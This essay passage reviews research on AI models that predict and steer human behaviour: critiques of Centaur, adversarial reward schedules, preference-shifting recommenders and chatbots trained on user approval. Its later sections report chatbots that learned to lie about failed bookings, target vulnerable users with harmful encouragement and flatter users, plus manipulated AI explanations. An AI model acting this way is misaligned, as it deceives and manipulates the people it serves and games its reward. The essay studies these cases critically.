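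Binz and colleagues had reported better results from their own simulations. In the horizon task, Centaur won 54.1 points on average, close to the 52.8 that people won, and explored to a similar degree. The two teams seem to disagree about the exploration, though winnings can match even if its timing differs. Binz and colleagues also found that simulated players of the two-step task varied much as people did, with some acting from habit, some planning ahead and some mixing the two. It would take many more than three games to know how often Centaur, which is supposed to handle any experiment, can replace participants.

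### Superhuman memory and the missing mechanism

People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (*Science*, 2025). According to Peters's lecture notes on their work, *Lecture 18* (2025), it recalled lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and when it failed it lost the whole list. Centaur had predicted human memory better than a cognitive model did for lists of the lengths used in the experiments. But a language model has access to every digit in its prompt, so nothing in its design makes it forget as people do.

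Bowers also told *Science* that a prompt could make Centaur respond in one millisecond, far faster than any person. Bowers and colleagues conclude that Centaur's designers never tested it severely and that the model lacks the basic limits of the human mind. They add that even if it passed such tests, we wouldn't know why people behave as they do.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examined the evidence that Centaur resembles the mind. Their framework for judging such claims, LAPITHS, has three criteria: how accurately a system predicts, how general it is, and how closely its internal structure follows that of the mind. They also described the two-step task to other language models without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

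The reanalysis also covered brain scans. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people playing the two-step task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without training on the task could predict it similarly well. This undermines the idea that a good fit to choices or scans is evidence of a humanlike mechanism. The reanalysis centred on one task, so it doesn't show that models without such training match Centaur on other tasks.

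The researchers who built Centaur have answered some of these criticisms. Their original paper described turning the model into a theory as the next step, so they accept that it isn't one yet. They had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study when *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* was published, but in 2026 many of them published a new test of how well Centaur generalises. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that Centaur predicted people better than its base model on tasks absent from its training data, with an effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This is a good reply to the charge that Centaur only memorised its experiments, but it doesn't address the digits or the free-running simulations.

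### Larger datasets and smaller models

The 2026 study introduced Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and covers a wider range of ages, countries and experiments than Psych-101. Binz and colleagues used it to compare ordinary language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training made the models worse at predicting people's responses, with an effect size of 0.11 for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. In the Qwen models, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Anyone who simulates customers with a standard chatbot may therefore be using the less accurate version of the model.

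The researchers also gave the models each participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results where available. This made almost no difference to predictions of individual behaviour, and results for digital twins were similarly weak.

Oh and Gobet asked whether Centaur needs to be so large. They trained 14 models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. With larger adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new people in familiar experiments. But on 18 new experiments, the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 beat a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that was not trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet suspect that adding new kinds of experiments would help more than adding participants to the old ones.

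They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable behaviour is, but only in the kinds of experiments the models were trained on. Such a model would stand in for the best possible predictor in Fudenberg's measure of completeness.

### What "better than a theory" can mean

A grocer who wants to predict a customer's next click needs only an accurate model, and one like Centaur may well be the best choice if the shop resembles the training data. A grocer planning a new kind of offer needs a model that predicts well in new situations, so results on familiar experiments are the wrong test. A grocer who wants to try out a new website on simulated shoppers needs a model that behaves realistically when it runs alone. Such a simulator can be valuable without explaining behaviour, and Namazova and colleagues compare this use to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without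 modelling how they fold.

Explaining behaviour is a separate goal from predicting it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can agree with a mechanical one although the two work in completely different ways. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argue that the same method could fit any data with enough regularity, even if no human produced them. Centaur predicted people's responses in a set of economic games with 64% accuracy, against 35% for an artificial agent's, but this doesn't answer the argument, because Centaur was trained on data from people.

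A theory that predicts badly doesn't explain much either. The formula for the expert ratings was as accurate as Centaur, and a grocer could learn from it that approval from the most reliable reviewer can outweigh several others. Language models may also help to write such theories. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a 2025 system in which a language model writes readable theories of behaviour as computer code. Its theories were at least as accurate as Centaur and the best models written by people.

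## Experiments that steer choices with a learned model

A model that predicts choices can also help someone find the conditions that would change them. Suppose the online grocer runs a promotion in which some packets of coffee contain a token worth €1. Over the next 100 days, the grocer must put tokens in a cheap coffee on 25 days and in a more expensive coffee on 25 days. It wants a customer who buys one packet a day to choose the expensive coffee as often as possible, and she sees a token only if she buys the packet that contains it. The grocer can't try thousands of plans on her, but it can try them on a model of how customers respond to tokens, then use the plan that works best on the model.

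Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this approach on real people in three tasks.

### Practising on a simulated person

For each task, the researchers first fitted a small recurrent neural network to the choices of people who had done the task without an adversary. The network reads one round at a time and updates a summary of what has happened so far. It uses this summary to calculate the probability of each possible next action, so it can stand in for a person.

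The researchers then trained the adversary, another network, to control this simulated person. In each round, the adversary selected what the simulated person would see or receive, and it was rewarded whenever the simulated person did what they wanted. It learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than anyone could run with human participants.

Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on real people. In two of the tasks, they fed the participant's choices into the simulated person in place of its own, so that its running summary described her. The adversary used that summary to select what she would get next. An adversary can have a benign goal, and the researchers built one to produce a fair outcome.

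### Two buttons with 25 rewards each

In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. They never saw what the other square would have paid. Before each choice, the adversary could place a reward behind one square, both or neither, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the whole session.

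The simulated person was built from data on 484 people published in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). When 157 new participants played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from two squares with equal rewards. The simulated person had chosen it 76% of the time.

The adversary exploited the fact that an unseen reward has no effect. If a participant is 80% likely to press the target, she has only a 20% chance of finding a reward placed behind the other square. An adversary that placed all 50 rewards at such moments would show her about 20 of the 25 behind the target and 5 of the 25 behind the other square.

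Simulated games show how the adversary created these moments. In one, the adversary began by placing several rewards in a row on the target. Once the simulated person was choosing the target regularly, the adversary used up the other square's rewards unnoticed and spaced out the target's rewards to save some for later. If the simulated person switched to the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. In another game, the simulated person tended to return to the target right after trying the other square without success, so the adversary placed a reward behind the other square immediately after each failed try.

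Dezfouli and colleagues describe the results as vulnerabilities of human choice, but the adversary could have misled a careful reasoner too, because much of its power came from controlling the evidence. Participants had no way of knowing that the rewards were equal, and it is reasonable to prefer a square that has given rewards more often.

The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate *Q* of what each square pays. After each press, the algorithm moves that square's estimate part of the way towards the result *r*, which is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise:

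$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

Suppose both estimates start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.2, and the algorithm chooses by softmax with a sensitivity of 5. One reward raises the target's estimate to 0.2 and its probability from 50% to 73%. After four presses without a reward, the estimate is still 0.08 and the probability 60%. The target remains the more likely choice as long as the other square has never produced a reward. The adversary therefore gave the Q-learner only a few rewards on the target in the first half of the session and none on the other square.

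| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | Real people | 70% |
| Simulated people | Simulated people | 76.4% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Real Q-learner | 73.4% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Simulated Q-learner | 73.8% |
| Simulated people | Simulated Q-learner | 55.2% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Simulated people | 58.1% |

In the last two rows, an adversary lost most of its influence when it faced a different kind of learner. Steering people effectively therefore required a model of how people learn, and a standard learning algorithm was a poor substitute.

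### Provoking mistakes and building trust

The second task measured self-control. In each of 350 rounds, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare symbol appeared in 10% of rounds, and the adversary could choose only which rounds those were. The adversary had no information about how the participant was doing.

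The 139 participants who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it provides little evidence about inattentive participants.

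The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could send some of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the partner returned anything from none to all of it. The adversary, which played the partner, had trained on a model of 232 people whose partner had returned random amounts.

One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random partner or the fair version did. It returned generous amounts at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone sent very little early on, it sometimes returned 75% to encourage larger investments.

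The fair version, which 155 people played against, tried to make both players' total earnings equal. If the participant sends *x* units, she keeps 20 − *x* and the partner receives 3*x*. Their earnings from that round are equal if the partner returns a share *q* such that

$$20 - x + 3xq = 3x(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{10}{3x}$$

If the investor sends 10 units, the partner should return a third, which leaves each of them with 20. If she sends fewer than 5, she ends up ahead even if the partner returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore also had to encourage larger investments, which it did by making high repayments in the early rounds. It produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random partner or the selfish adversary. The two adversaries used the same model of human behaviour and differed only in their goals.

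### Keeping a shared fund alive

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a similar method to benefit whole groups. Four players shared a fund of 200 units. In each round, an allocator divided money from the fund among them, and each player decided how much of their share to return. Returned money grew by 40%, up to the fund's original size. If the allocator handed out the whole fund, the players had to return 71% of it to restore it, but each player would earn more by keeping their share while the others returned theirs.

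The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, then trained an allocator on these imitations to maximise the players' total earnings. They compared it with three hand-written rules, using 40 groups of real people for each. The rules divided the fund equally, in proportion to what each player had last returned, or by a mixture of the two.

| Allocator | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
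|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Mixture | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% |
| Trained allocator | 65% | about 36% |

Players earned about 150% more in total under the trained allocator than under proportional shares, the best of the three rules, and their earnings were more equal. The trained allocator adjusted its generosity to the size of the fund and often excluded players who returned too little, but only briefly. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing received nothing from then on.

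After studying this behaviour, the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule was just as successful, and players liked it better. A learned model may therefore be most useful for discovering a policy that people can understand and run without the model.

The simulated games matched the real ones closely, probably in part because the simulated players had learned from people playing under many different allocation rules. The simulated people in the two-button task, by contrast, had learned only from conditions without an adversary.

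### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein's 2019 paper announced an open competition on the two-button task. Entrants had to assign 25 rewards to each button so that people would choose the target button as often as possible. In the static track, entrants fixed the schedule in advance, which left about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each choice. The organisers wanted to know whether "choice engineering", which uses quantitative models, works better than "choice architecture", which uses psychological rules of thumb.

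Their own simulations had shown that a model helps only if it is accurate. The table shows how often a simulated Q-learner chose the target under schedules designed in different ways. The rule of thumb was to put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other button's at the end.

| Basis of the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 55% | – |
| Q-learning, the correct model | 64% | 70% |
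| CATIE, a wrong model in this case | 53% | 52% |

CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration) is a compact psychological theory by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. It assumes, for example, that people judge an option by what happened after similar recent outcomes, and that they sometimes just repeat their last choice.

The competition tested the entries on 3,521 online workers, each of whom faced one schedule or program. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE and significantly outperformed those that used Q-learning or intuition alone. As in the prediction contests with gambles, a theory that combined several human tendencies did better than a generic algorithm.

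However, the largest effect in the competition came from a program without a quantitative model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, an entry in the dynamic track that led 262 people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. Its two versions beat the best static schedule by about 5 percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%.

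The idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who, while testing static schedules, kept saying they had figured out the logic. RaCaS therefore rewarded the target button in a pattern that participants could discover. At first it rewarded every second press of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a participant tried the other button, the pattern stopped until she committed to the target again. RaCaS placed the other button's rewards where a committed participant would miss them, or left them until the end.

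Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. The experiment can't establish this, because RaCaS also hid the other button's rewards, as Dezfouli's adversary did. A version that hid those rewards equally well but rewarded the target irregularly would show how much the regularity contributed.

The case for quantitative models is also weaker than the organisers' conclusion suggests. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, their best static schedule relied on intuition and achieved about 64%, not significantly different from the winner of that track. CATIE may have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group without clearly beating the best of them. The success of RaCaS doesn't show that intuition is better, though, because RaCaS could respond to each participant and the CATIE schedule couldn't. The fairest comparison for RaCaS is probably Dezfouli's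 adversary, a flexible network that could also respond to participants. It achieved 70% in a separate experiment, which was no better than RaCaS achieved with a handwritten rule.

### Explanations that change a decision

In the two-button task, the adversary controlled everything participants learned about the rewards. Li and Yin (2024) controlled much less in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their participants used advice from an AI model to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored how much each feature had contributed to it. The researchers changed only these scores, not the recommendations.

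The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict people's final decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The training data came from 42 to 80 people per task, and the network predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. The researchers then adjusted the scores step by step to make a decision they had chosen more likely, while keeping the scores' total in favour of the recommendation.

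Suppose the AI model predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and someone wants participants to doubt it:

| Feature | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Education | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Working hours | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Age | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The altered explanation still supports the prediction, but much less convincingly, so a participant may reject correct advice even though the advice has not changed.

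The researchers tested a harmful version designed to make decisions less fair, for example by favouring men over women in the income task. They measured the gap between groups in wrong "yes" answers and in wrong "no" answers. Compared with two standard kinds of explanation, the altered explanations significantly widened the gap in wrong "yes" answers for income and reoffending, and the gap in wrong "no" answers for biased texts. The evidence for toxic texts was only marginal.

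A helpful version steered people towards the answer given by a statistical combination of human and AI judgements. It significantly improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where participants were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and understandable as the standard ones, and trusted the AI model about as much. Li and Yin take this as evidence that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and Li and Yin asked them for ratings, not whether anything seemed suspicious. The results do show that the changes didn't make the explanations look worse, so user ratings are a poor safeguard against such changes.

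An AI assistant can also use a model of people's trust to decide when to give wrong answers. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) found that this harmed team decisions more when the model was learned than when it was a cognitive model.

### Steering as a test of a model

Dan and Loewenstein propose comparing theories of behaviour by how well researchers can use them to steer people. Researchers usually compare how well theories fit existing data, and must then decide how much to penalise complicated theories. In a steering contest, researchers use each theory to design a reward schedule, and the theory whose schedule shifts people's choices most wins, however many parameters it has. The contest also tests theories in unfamiliar conditions, because each schedule depends on a prediction about a sequence of rewards that people may never have faced.

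The result depends on how well a theory's supporters search the possible schedules as well as on the theory itself, so a good theory can lose. A schedule can also win without a theory that makes precise predictions, as RaCaS did. Steering is a narrow test, since a theory needs to be right only about the behaviour its schedule exploits.

Another approach is to search for tasks where a model should fail. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, had 1,400 people predict sequences of zeros and ones. They began with independent outcomes, like flips of a biased coin, and trained a network to imitate people's predictions. A computer then searched for the kind of sequence on which this network would do worst compared with an ideal learner. It found one in which zeros and ones almost always alternated, so counting how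 often each had appeared didn't help predict the next one.

People did better on the new sequences than the network predicted, in this and every later round. The researchers added each new set of human data to the training data and searched again. By the sixth round, retraining hardly changed how well the network did on the newest kind of sequence, which suggests that there was little left to find. Networks trained on these difficult sequences also had smaller worst-case errors than networks trained on randomly chosen ones.

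Simulated people were easier to steer than real ones, perhaps because the adversary exploited errors in the model. An adversary looks for situations in which its simulated person responds strongly, and some of those responses will be errors. Dezfouli and colleagues recognise this risk and kept their networks small to reduce it. They also suggest that the participants who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary. When the network imitated Q-learning, an exact and unchanging algorithm, instead of people, the simulated and real results were almost the same. The researchers propose retraining the simulated person on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the experiment, which would show how much of the difference between simulated and real people comes from errors in the model.

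### Beyond the laboratory

The two-button task made steering unusually easy because the buttons were interchangeable, so the adversary had no existing preference to overcome. But a customer who dislikes the expensive coffee will notice its taste whatever tokens come with it. She can also read reviews, ask a friend or shop elsewhere. The experiments lasted at most a few hundred rounds and did not test whether people kept favouring the target afterwards.

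Participants also had little reason to be careful. In the competition they received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward. Those who faced RaCaS earned about 25 cents from rewards on average, no more than if they had pressed at random. Participants who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents and the rest earned 24.6, so falling for the pattern may have cost people about 3 cents. They might have explored more if they had stood to lose much more.

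Evidence from outside such tasks suggests much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges that found an average effect size of 0.04 after adjusting for the tendency to publish only successes, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The interventions are very different, but the contrast is a good reason not to expect a 70% success rate from a message or a rearranged web page.

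The laboratory results probably apply best to services that control most of what a user sees and when rewards arrive. A mobile game can time its prizes, and a video feed can decide when the next funny clip appears. Such services have some advantages over the experimenters, because they can observe the same person for years and keep updating their models with her responses. The experimenters chose their targets deliberately, but a service that trains a program to maximise viewing time could steer its users without anyone planning it.

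## Systems that change the preferences they learn

A recommender is a program that selects what each user of a feed or shop sees. It learns from their clicks, but what it shows them can also change what they click on later. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender that maximises clicks over several months may get the most clicks by shifting users towards those tastes.

### How changing a user raises clicks

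Suppose a feed shows a user ten posts a day, either a mixed selection or only extreme political posts. The number she clicks on depends on her tastes:

| Her tastes | Clicks on ten mixed posts | Clicks on ten extreme posts |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 4 | 2 |
| Extreme | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a user starts with varied tastes, and five days of extreme posts are enough to change them. Mixed posts bring 4 clicks a day, or 120 over 30 days. Extreme posts bring 2 clicks a day for the first five days, while she still dislikes them, and 7 a day after that, for a total of 5 × 2 + 25 × 7 = 185. Extreme posts take the lead by the ninth day, with 38 clicks to 36. A recommender that maximises the monthly total will show her extreme posts from the start, while one that maximises each day's clicks separately will keep showing her mixed posts.

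A system can change users' preferences without anyone intending it to. A reinforcement learning program tries different sequences of posts on many users and repeats the ones that bring the most clicks. Users who happen to see extreme posts early click more later, so the program shows that sequence more often. It doesn't need to represent users' tastes to do this. Replacing clicks with satisfaction ratings wouldn't remove the problem, because a user whose tastes have become extreme may be sincerely satisfied with extreme posts.

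In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for people who can change from one set of preferences to another but can't change back. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it (7 against 4 in the example), a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence them. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

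*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes work by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning program learned to tamper with simulated users' political preferences. The researchers had designed these users to become more polarised when they saw opposing views, an effect that a 2018 study had found on social media, and the program discovered how to use it.

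### Forecasting shifts and penalising them

Before releasing a new recommender, a company could try to predict how it would change users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this with records from older recommenders. They train a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from what she saw and chose. A softmax choice formula turns the estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

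The researchers forecast the effect of a new recommender by simulation. The recommender selects the next items, and the researchers draw a choice from the network's prediction and add it to the user's history. After repeating this for many steps, they can compare the preferences that different recommenders would produce.

They also need a way to decide which changes are acceptable. Instead of defining harmful changes, they list a few "safe shifts" that they trust and treat large departures from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly selected items, which they use as a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. If *x* describes the item she chooses and *u* her preferences, the distance from a safe shift is

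$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The first term is how much she values her choices under her current preferences, and the second is how much she would have valued them under the safe preferences. The distance is large if she now enjoys things that her earlier self would have disliked. The penalised recommender maximises the summed value of her choices under her actual preferences and under each of the two kinds of safe preferences.

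All the tests used simulated users, with preferences represented as directions on a circle. The users were designed to choose more consistently when their preferences lay in two regions of the circle, so that moving them there would be advantageous. The table shows the value of users' choices by each standard.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items | Sum |
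|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement but led users to choose things they would initially have valued at about zero. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to the safe ones. The penalised recommender's high sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

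The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users, which a company couldn't safely do with real people. When the researchers trained recommenders only on the learned model of users, the penalty still raised the sum, from 3.4 to 15.5. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one, estimating its sum at 7.2, about twice the true value. Perhaps the unpenalised recommender exploited the model's errors, as an adversary trained on a simulated person can.

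Real preferences may change in ways this simulation leaves out, for example because a user learns something about the world. Which shifts count as safe is also debatable. A random feed influences people too, and a penalty for shifts outside the safe list would count against a service that taught someone to enjoy opera. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a looser rule, which limits how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline. Where preferences can't be observed, a company could compare what people choose in a fixed setting. Someone would still have to set the limits and the baseline.

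### Making people easier to predict

A company that sells predictions has another reason to change people's behaviour. Data scientists normally reduce a model's error by improving its predictions, but a platform can also reduce the error by moving people's behaviour towards what the model predicted. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a platform wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer. Each score predicts how often a driver will use the platform's app while driving in the next week.

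Suppose the platform predicts 30 uses for a driver who would otherwise make 20. If it sends her extra notifications and she makes 27, the error falls from 10 to 3. The insurer sees an accurate model, although the platform knows no more about drivers than before. The notifications also make her more dangerous. The accuracy will disappear if the insurer uses the scores for drivers the platform isn't steering.

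A reinforcement learning program could learn to do this if it were rewarded for the accuracy of predictions already made. Shmueli and Tafti say that they offer no new evidence that platforms behave this way. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a program built to maximise clicks can get more of them by making people's preferences more predictable. Similarly, in Carroll's simulation, the program earned more reward when users chose consistently.

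### Whose preferences should count

The penalty for leaving safe shifts assumes that a user's earlier preferences deserve some weight. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine this assumption by letting the reward function itself change. They write θ for a person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how she judges an outcome, such as her beliefs and moods. The same action can then have a different reward under each θ, and a designer must decide which one to use:

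$$\text{current: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the system's action and *H* is the last step. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would rate the first step at −100. Once converted, he would rate each further step at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, the total is already +100 after three steps, so the system converts him.

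If only his final preferences count, his objections along the way don't, so the system has even more freedom. Converting him is optimal even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the way chatbots are usually trained, with people judging an answer after reading it. Such training can reward whatever makes the answer look good in retrospect, including flattery and leaving things out.

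Giving all the weight to Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and pull him back if he begins to lose interest. Learning his preferences again later may not help, since by then he may ask for more of the same.

A system that serves someone's initial preferences can even have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he is.

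The paper compares eight rules:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Current ones at each moment | Rewards moving people to tastes that score higher |
| Final ones | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial ones | Can prevent people from changing, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still allow unwanted influence |
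| Current ones, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change people |
| All of them, each with a veto | Often allows only doing nothing |

The last rule allows a policy only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This permits some influence, such as lessons that both the beginner and the expert would welcome. But Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy theories, so the system must not influence him.

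The difficulty arises because a person's possible selves want different things, so almost any action helps some of them at the expense of others. If the rule favours one self, the system may change people in ways the others would reject. If each self has a veto, the system can't teach violin to a reluctant pupil who would later be grateful. The violin teacher and the conspiracy feed could both score −100 now and +100 later, so we can't tell them apart by their scores. Somebody must judge which changes are legitimate, and could reasonably consider what people want for their own development. Franklin and colleagues call these wants meta-preferences, and Carroll's model can't express them directly.

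Comparing eight rules on small examples doesn't prove that a better rule is impossible. But the examples already give the system perfect knowledge of people's preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

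### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot companies can collect millions of ratings from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater, but a user reveals a lot about herself in the conversation she rates. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from such ratings. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on ratings from simulated users. The standard version of the same model played most of the users.

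The model had ordinary safety training and mostly behaved well at first. After a few rounds, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, the model told users their tickets were booked. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In a more realistic version of the conversations resembling therapy, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model earns 98 approvals if it gives everyone sound advice and 2 if it encourages everyone, but it earns all 100 if it can tell the users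 apart. Being rare doesn't protect the 2 users, because the model can target them without losing approval from the other 98.

The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, and stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and the tests didn't distinguish the trained model from the original when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

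These experiments show that approval can reward deception, but not that a chatbot will change what people want. Most of the harmful strategies gained approval without changing the users, in conversations of one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The vulnerable users were also written to be easy to exploit. In a study with real people, which Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right.

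A few months later, approval ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

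OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. A trial that measures users' approval can therefore miss the harm a model does by seeking that approval. OpenAI released several changes together, including changes to memory, so it is unclear from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

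In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should reduce flattery that users come to resent, just as a longer horizon reduces clickbait. But it could also reward a chatbot for making users more dependent or easier to please, because those users might report high satisfaction for years.

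Flattery could also affect careful users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates people who update their beliefs perfectly while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. Some of them become confident in false beliefs. This happens much less often to users who suspect that the chatbot flatters them, but it still happens. They quickly notice extreme flattery and become sceptical, so moderate flattery may be more dangerous to them. These results come from a mathematical model, so we can't use them to estimate how often real users are affected.

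### Do feeds change what people think?

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one, but weaker evidence that people's underlying wants changed, because people can click on different things when their feed changes even if their tastes stay the same.

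Most research on attitudes is about politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer like-minded sources also found no effect on either.

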